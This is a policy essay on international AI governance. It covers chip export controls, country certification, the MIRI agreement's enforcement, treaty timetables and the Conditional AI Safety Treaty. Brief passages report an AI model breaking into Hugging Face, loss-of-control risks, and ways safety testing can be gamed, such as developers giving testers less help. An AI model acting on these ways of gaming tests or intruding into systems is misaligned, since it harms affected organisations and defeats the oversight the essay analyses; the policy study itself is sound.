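| Evidence | Chip registry, audits, agency monitoring | Audits of a country's AI laws and its ability to enforce them | Inspections, intelligence, whistleblowers |
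| Appeal | None described; exporters can reassess a country that complies | None described; the country can fix the problem with outside help | The Council reviews an action, possibly after it has happened |
| Earlier steps needed | National regulation and agency safeguards | National regulators and agreed minimum standards | A treaty, chip tracking and inspections |

### Chips in exchange for regulation

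Belfield models his proposed Secure Chips Agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that members may export nuclear material to most countries only under IAEA safeguards. Exporters would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that meet the safeguards of an International AI Agency.

In Phase 1, every advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Phase 2 adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at every stage. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder is held responsible. Auditors would visit suppliers and data centers at random. They could check just a sample of chips, because anyone secretly building a frontier cluster has to divert a large number of them.

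Phase 3 puts controls inside the chips. Some would confirm a chip's location. Others would limit how fast chips exchange data, so a buyer could use them for ordinary work but not join them into a large training cluster. The strongest would slow or stop a chip unless an outside party kept renewing its permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which 10,000 tiny security blocks each count down a usage allowance. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. Phase 4 is the cutoff for countries outside the agency's system.

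The plan is narrow enough to start with few participants. By Belfield's figures, fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, and the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. New generations also come out so quickly that a country could not stay at the frontier by stockpiling older chips.

China is the weak point in Belfield's proposed agreement. He argues that the agreement would treat China better than the existing controls do, because it offers a way to regain access. But he also expects China to stay outside the agency whose approval it would need. China could then regain access only if the agency inspected and approved non-member countries.

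### The chip route in 2026

Belfield expected American export controls to last because both parties supported them. They have lasted, but their strictness has varied. In December 2025 Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the limits again. Access in 2025 depended on payment, and better regulation would not have secured it. Offering chips in exchange for compliance works only if the other side believes it will get them by complying and not otherwise.

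Smuggling also weakens the controls. In 2024 Belfield considered it too small to matter much, but a year later the MIRI agreement estimated that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of these chips in a single cluster could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes such a cluster unlikely but also makes the chips harder to find.

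In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They allege that the group used dummy servers to deceive auditors. If so, counting servers in a warehouse does little to show where the chips are, and the audits in Belfield's Phase 2 would have to identify the chips electronically.

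According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, export controls depend on officials being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls don't provide these abilities. A chip registry would help officials notice transfers through third countries at little cost, so it makes sense to build one whether or not governments agree on the rest.

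Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, gives Chinese developers an alternative to Nvidia. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Nvidia makes millions, and its best chips are more capable. Losing access to them still slows a Chinese developer and raises its costs, but would no longer force it to stop. Despite years of controls, Z.ai came close enough to the leading American developers to worry CAISI.

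It is unclear how long the suppliers' leverage will last. The on-chip tools are unlikely to be ready before the 2030s, so Belfield's third phase could begin just as the suppliers lose the power to insist on it. Better algorithms weaken the threat of a cutoff sooner, and so does carrying it out, because each cutoff gives the excluded country another reason to buy from Huawei.

It would be wise to use the leverage from American chips early, to build institutions that can outlast it. A country that accepted inspections in 2028 to get the chips would have a regulator, trained staff and several years of experience with inspectors by 2034. It might keep this system even if it could then buy chips elsewhere. Waiting for perfect chips would waste the years when the offer is most attractive.

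### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. In the version they sketch, the regulator would license frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centers would have to turn away unlicensed developers or risk losing their own licenses, so a company that defied its regulator would have trouble finding anywhere to train its models.

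National regulators would inspect the companies, which would keep most company secrets from foreign officials. A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies instead of building its own regulator. The proposal excludes military AI, so a government could still escape the rules by moving a project into its armed forces.

The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines, but it can't ground an aircraft. The FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short of ICAO standards. Similarly, ports can detain or refuse ships from countries that fail to meet international shipping rules. Both systems separate the body that finds the facts from the governments that impose the penalty. ICAO also helps countries fix the problems its audits find. After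 it audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there.

The IAIO's members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. To be certified, a country might have to put these restrictions into its own law. That would help enforcement, because punishing another state normally takes political effort that each government hopes another will make. With the restrictions already in law, the penalty would apply automatically unless a government made an effort to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues concede that the same rule makes the system harder to launch, and that the departure of one large market could unravel it.

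The import ban is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A washing machine may contain a part that an engineer designed with a chatbot, and no customs officer could tell. A broad reading of the ban would cover almost everything an uncertified country sells. A ban on AI services and models would be easier to enforce, although people could still download published weights.

Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start by agreeing on standards and let trade draw in the others. The governments behind the September 2026 call for mandatory testing are an obvious founding group. Their leverage includes the European market and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

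The United States would fail an honest audit in December 2026 because it has no binding federal rules for frontier models. The founders would have to ban the American AI services that their own companies and hospitals use every day, which no European government is likely to do. The founders would therefore have to begin with a standard that American developers can meet through state law and voluntary audits, and publish a date for raising it.

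### What the anti-money-laundering lists achieved

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, offers the best evidence on certifying countries. It publishes a grey list of countries that have promised to fix weak rules against money laundering, and a black list of countries with more serious failings. FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures against them, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by Finanssivalvonta, the Finnish financial regulator.

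At regular meetings, FATF's members decide which countries to list, based on evaluations of each country's laws and practice. Countries leave the grey list by finishing an agreed plan and passing an on-site visit, as Algeria and Namibia did in June (FATF, 2026). This process gives them a clear way off the list, but no appeal to an independent judge.

Governments do respond to pressure from FATF. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. In an early success, the Pacific island state of Nauru abolished 400 shell banks to get off a previous blacklist in 2005 (Money Laundering Bulletin's *Blacklist shrinks to two*).

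The FATF grey list works because banks take it as a warning, even though it does not prohibit any transaction. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared money flows before and after listing and estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. They tried to separate the effect of the listing from the effect of what banks had already learned during the evaluation. Some earlier studies found almost no effect, while one summarized in White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* put the fall at 7.6 percent of GDP.

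An AI certificate could work the same way. Insurers, banks and cloud companies might avoid an uncertified country before any government told them to. But the penalty would also continue after the country complied. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 percent of the effect reversed after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. Countries that expect this have less reason to comply quickly.

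The compliance figures are also better evidence of changes in law than of changes in crime. A country can copy a model statute and then fail to enforce it, and the study measured money flows rather than money laundering. Nigeria was one of the last two countries on the early blacklist. Two decades later it was on the grey list, which it left in October 2025 (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025)). FATF's latest round of evaluations puts more weight on whether the rules work in practice, and an AI body should do so from the start.

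The fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries very open to trade and foreign capital. The United States and China, which matter most for frontier AI, would feel a listing much less. Certification is therefore a good way to stop smaller countries from becoming havens for unregulated developers, but it would do little to discipline the two leaders.

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban affected somewhat stronger economies. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and restrictions on products containing CFCs were to follow. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992. But the ban worked alongside cheap substitutes for CFCs and money for poorer countries, and an AI treaty could offer only the money.

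### From sanctions to sabotage

Under the MIRI agreement, members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a country might join, build factories and then leave.

If one member suspects another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council can then order an inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

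These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards but too long to interrupt a smaller breach. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in 28 hours, before the accused had to reply. The same cluster would need almost four months for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's rules begin, so the procedure could interrupt a serious attempt at the frontier.

The last enforcement step is what MIRI calls "protective actions": cyberattacks, seizing chips, or destroying a data center. A member may take them when it has "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, it should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. Other members promise not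 to retaliate.

A single government decides whether to attack, and the Council reviews that decision, possibly after the damage is done. The United States and China could probably each block a finding against themselves, just as they could block an inspection.

MIRI's proposal makes leaving almost impossible. A departing country must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains a possible target afterward. MIRI wants to prevent a repeat of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. But governments will be much more hesitant to join if they can never safely leave.

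### Coercion, retaliation and force

Many countries would face these penalties under rules they did not write. Belfield responds that exporters have a right to protect themselves from a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by leaving them unregulated. That is a fair defense of refusing to sell, but it does not justify an off-switch in chips that a country has already paid for, and even less an attack on a country that never signed the agreement.

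Belfield accepts that critics could call his agreement as unequal as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as buyers who might resent it. American companies would also gain whenever the US government judged a foreign competitor's country unsafe. The best protection is to apply the same test to the exporting countries and have someone else carry it out. If the United States would not pass, it should not refuse chips to others on safety grounds.

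Retaliation is mainly a practical problem, because it can lead negotiators who are not considering AI safety to bargain away a chip cutoff. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export licensing requirements for rare earths, which factories around the world need for magnets. Within a month China and the United States agreed to a truce. China suspended the new requirements, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Writing a cutoff's conditions into a treaty or statute would make it harder to bargain away, but could not stop a government from giving in if its car factories were about to close.

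The most serious objection is to the use of force. MIRI argues that states would act against a mortal threat anyway, so it is better to agree on limits in advance. It cites the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data center in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat is believable mainly against weaker countries. MIRI mentions an alternative for China and the United States, in which each could permanently shut down the other's chips. This would be less violent than a missile strike, but both would have to trust that nobody could trigger a shutdown by mistake or steal the keys.

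An enforcer with this much power needs checks. Whoever controls the world's supply of advanced chips could use it to win a trade dispute or punish a critic. Trager and colleagues warn that governments might use their proposed organization for unrelated political ends, and recommend a board that includes technical experts, civil society, and countries with and without frontier developers. An accused country also needs a body to hear its case. The World Trade Organization is not a good choice for this role because its appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019.

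A small independent tribunal could judge alleged violations. The agency would publish its evidence, with secrets removed, and the tribunal would rule within a few weeks. Penalties would expire unless the agency renewed them with fresh evidence. Chip sales could stop while the case was pending, because an exporter can ship a wrongly delayed order a month later. Sabotage and military action should have to wait for the ruling except in the most extreme emergency, because nobody can undo them.

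## Setting a timetable that keeps up with AI

Governments have to build a regulator, an inspectorate or a tribunal before they need it in an emergency. The nine bodies and rules below took between 4 months and about 17 years to go from an early proposal to operation or legal force, with a median of 43 months.

| Body or rule | Counted from | In force or working | Months | Months after signing or adoption |
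|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | Draft, April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 1 |
| US Federal Aviation Agency | Bill, May 1958 | December 1958 | 7 | 4 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Recommendation, September 2024 | February 2026 | 17 | No treaty |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Identical US and Soviet drafts, August 1967 | March 1970 | 31 | 20 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | 43 | 9 |
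| Montreal Protocol | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | January 1989 | 46 | 16 |
| US safety approval for drugs | FDA's request, 1933 | June 1938 | About 60 | 0 |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | AI Act proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 | 26 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Start of talks, 1980 | April 1997 | About 205 | 51 |

The three fastest had advantages that are hard to repeat. Chinese ministries did not need an elected parliament's approval, the aviation agency took over the staff of an older one, and the UN panel has no powers. The choice of starting dates also makes them look faster. The aviation agency opened seven months after a senator introduced the bill, but 30 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

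Ratification alone often takes about two years. In KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a list of treaty dates from a nonprofit that works on access to knowledge, the median time from signature to entry into force is about 22 months for treaties outside intellectual property. The number of ratifications required explains little of the variation. The UN climate convention needed 50 and took 22 months, while a convention on underwater heritage needed 20 and took more than seven years. The median understates the typical wait because it excludes treaties that never took effect.

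### Adding up one plan

Suppose a new Congress takes up a bill like the SAFE AI Act in January 2027 and passes it by July, which would be quick. Most of its powers take effect 18 months later. Governments then spend two years negotiating an inspection treaty, about as long as the Council of Europe's AI convention took, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Ratification takes the median time given by KEI. Training inspectors takes another year, though that is a guess and the chemical weapons inspectorate had more than four years to prepare.

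| Step | Months | Finished, one step at a time | Finished, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a US statute | 6 | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| Wait for its main powers | 18 | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| Negotiate a treaty | 24 | January 2031 | January 2029 |
| Ratify it | 22 | November 2032 | November 2030 |
| Train inspectors | 12 | November 2033 | January 2030 |

The plan takes 82 months if its steps are carried out one at a time. AI agents have improved a great deal in much less time. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

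That is about three percentage points a month. If that rate held, agents would match professionals on every project by the summer of 2028, about six months before the main American powers took effect. Even at a quarter of that rate, they would do so in mid-2033, still before the inspectors were ready. Assuming a constant rate is crude, because the last projects may be the hardest, and the index measures paid work rather than danger. But the estimates suggest how much could change while governments were still writing their rules.

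Overlapping the steps cuts the plan to 46 months. Treaty talks would begin in January 2027 alongside the work in Congress, and a preparatory commission would train inspectors while parliaments ratified the treaty. The treaty would take effect in November 2030, two years sooner. But if ratification took as long as it did for the chemical weapons treaty, even the overlapping plan would last until April 2033.

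In the overlapping plan, the American powers would be ready 22 months before the treaty. Starting them sooner would protect Americans earlier but would not bring the treaty forward. Only an earlier start to the talks, faster talks or faster ratification could do that. Every month that Washington and Beijing put off negotiating delays the inspectors by a month.

### Steps that have to wait

Some steps cannot overlap because one depends on the result of another. Parliaments cannot ratify a treaty that diplomats have not finished. Inspectors cannot use monitoring tools built into chips until engineers have developed them, which is unlikely before 2032. If a treaty took effect in 2030, inspectors would have to start by counting chips and visiting data centers.

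The Institute for Security and Technology found similar dependencies in the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Several of the duties it lists rely on things that do not exist yet, including certified assessors and agreed ways to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve AI. A law can require such measurements years before anyone can make them. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

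Transparency reports are the easiest duty to impose early, because the largest developers already publish them and California and the EU have templates. Mandatory testing is harder to start early. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would stop few releases if testing methods fell behind. Congress can override state law with a single sentence in a statute, and could easily do so years before the federal replacement works.

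### Ways to save time

An emergency power can start on the day a law takes effect, because officials can use it without finished standards or a large staff. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. On the timetable above, that power would start around July 2027. Hashim and colleagues still consider the 18-month wait for most of the bill's other measures the draft's biggest problem.

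Treaties have a comparable shortcut called provisional application, which lets governments agree to follow all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. Governments applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it. An AI treaty could use provisional application to start chip declarations and practice inspections at signature, in January 2029, saving 22 months.

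A government can usually end provisional application of a treaty just by telling the other parties that it will not ratify. Provisional application therefore suits declarations better than limits on training, which a country would accept only if it expected its rivals to stay bound. Officials also need a domestic law to make companies comply. Legislators could include the power to collect declarations in the 2027 statute, without waiting for the treaty.

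Preparing a draft in advance saves time once a crisis has made people willing to act. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, introduced in the U.S. Congress on September 29, 2025, would have commissioned one. Besides the oversight recommendation due within 360 days, the text on congress.wiki calls for officials to provide options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". If Congress had enacted the bill the day it was introduced, the recommendation would have been due by September 24, 2026, five days before six companies signed their voluntary accord with Trump.

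*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more speculative shortcut, in which governments would build their AI agents to obey instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. If this worked, countries would need less intrusive monitoring of one another's agents. Such monitoring is likely to be a sticking point in negotiations, even after a crisis. But the proposal does not address agents that private companies deploy, and each government would still need proof that its rivals' agents were built this way.

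Governments can also act sooner if they know they will get a chance to correct mistakes. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Roll Call described a three-year limit in the Great American AI Act that would have required Congress to vote again to keep overriding state AI laws. A sunset clause makes less sense for a basic safety power, because opponents could wait for it to expire.

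A review clause suits such powers better, because the old rule stays in force until officials replace it. It is especially useful for compute thresholds, which become outdated as algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for reviews at intervals ranging from a couple of months to a year. An American agency would find the shorter interval hard to meet, because it normally has to invite and consider public comments before changing a binding rule. Congress could let the agency make quick, temporary changes to a threshold and consult the public afterwards.

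### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

A trigger lets governments agree on a strict measure before they agree that they need it. The fullest example is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in TIME in November 2024. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a repost of that article, credits the idea to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists, who had called for "if-then commitments" that take effect once AI systems show certain dangerous capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues worked out the details in 2025.

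In their version, a compute threshold determines which models need close attention. AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. Public testers examine each model above the threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approve, and have access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management. The rules would ideally cover military projects as well as commercial ones, and both the United States and China would have to join.

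The institutes also decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse. If it does, the governments must make sure its development stops. Under the broader 2024 version, each country would halt all potentially unsafe training within its borders once AI came too close to loss of control. A developer could continue by showing that its model's risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, or one such event in 50,000 years. No evaluator can measure a risk that small in an AI model, so leaving the judgment to the institutes, as the 2025 version does, is more practical.

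A dangerous model might never be tested if it falls below the compute threshold that triggers testing. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference, and experts disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training. If later training didn't count, a developer could stay below the threshold and then make the model more capable.

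The tests could also be wrong. Small changes in a question's wording can considerably change a model's score, and a model might pass one checkpoint and become dangerous before the next. A developer that wanted to avoid a pause could exploit these weaknesses, for example by giving testers less help than it gives its own staff.

Even an alarming test result may not prove that a model is dangerous. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, points out that a model can answer hard biology questions without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests tests that would convince a skeptic, such as a randomized trial with non-experts. Requiring such a trial would make the trigger harder to dispute, but the trial could take months. A treaty could pause training while it runs.

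The proposal is unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause begins only when they determine that it does. An institute could easily reach neither conclusion, especially if a developer withheld access. The treaty should require a pause in that case too, because otherwise developers could improve their chances of continuing by refusing to cooperate.

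Another weakness is that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. The American institute would then have to declare that an American company must stop, while its Chinese counterpart kept quiet about a similar model. Letting a second country's experts watch the tests would help, but both governments would worry about secrets leaking.

One reader of the 2024 article summed up the approach as "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". The objection is fair if governments wait for clear signs of danger, because they would have very little time to respond. Setting the trigger well below the dangerous level gives them more time but makes an unnecessary pause more likely. A trigger also doesn't speed up ratification, and governments can use it to stop a model only after the treaty is in force, which would be November 2030 on the overlapping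 timetable.

### How soon governments need the powers

People who want these powers soonest mainly worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. The 2024 article warned that one breakthrough on the scale of the transformer might lead to AGI after a few months of training, so the rules have to exist beforehand. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker says that an American race to beat China might leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems. If so, even an 18-month wait could be too long.

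Others expect AI to change society more slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

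Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Those agents came before Claude Fable 5.2, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. They want governments to reform existing institutions and make society more resilient to attacks and accidents, even when dangerous models are widely available.

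Their argument is persuasive for jobs, medicine and most of the economy, where employers and officials have to change how they work before AI has its full effect. It is weaker for cyberattacks. No organization had to adopt OpenAI's model before it broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A power to stop a model therefore has to keep pace with what models can do, while rules on hiring or medical devices can follow the slower pace at which employers and hospitals adopt AI.

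If organizations are slow to change, a new regulator will take years to become competent, so even people who doubt that superintelligence is close have a reason to start building the regulator now. Work on resilience can also start now, because a hospital can improve its computer security without waiting for a treaty. Those who think superintelligence is close and those who doubt it could also share a measure of how much AI research AI can do by itself, which one side needs as a trigger and the other as an early warning.

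### The risks of haste

Acting quickly can also lock in a bad rule. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill could use up Congress's current interest in AI and prevent stronger regulation later. He added that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Congress might pass such a bill quickly because it requires little, and then consider the subject closed.

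International deadlines create similar pressure. The Council of Europe wanted to finish its AI convention by March 2024, but in January the talks stalled over an American-led effort to limit it to public bodies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States and several allies threatened not to sign if it also covered companies. The final text lets each government choose how to deal with private companies, and the United States signed it that September. The convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU, UK and US sign international treaty addressing risks of AI* (2024). The Council got a treaty in about two years, but its coverage of the companies that build frontier models is weak.

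Haste can also concentrate power, because the quickest arrangements need the fewest people to agree. An emergency order may depend on one cabinet secretary, and the MIRI agreement would leave its rules to two governments. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a flexible regulator, one that keeps updating its own standards, stays open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology, which for frontier AI usually means the developers.

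How fast a government moves should depend partly on how easily a later one could undo the decision. An emergency order that expires after 45 days does limited damage if it is wrong, and few people would regret training inspectors too early. Permanent pre-emption and treaty voting rules deserve more time, because the companies and governments that benefit from them will resist any change.
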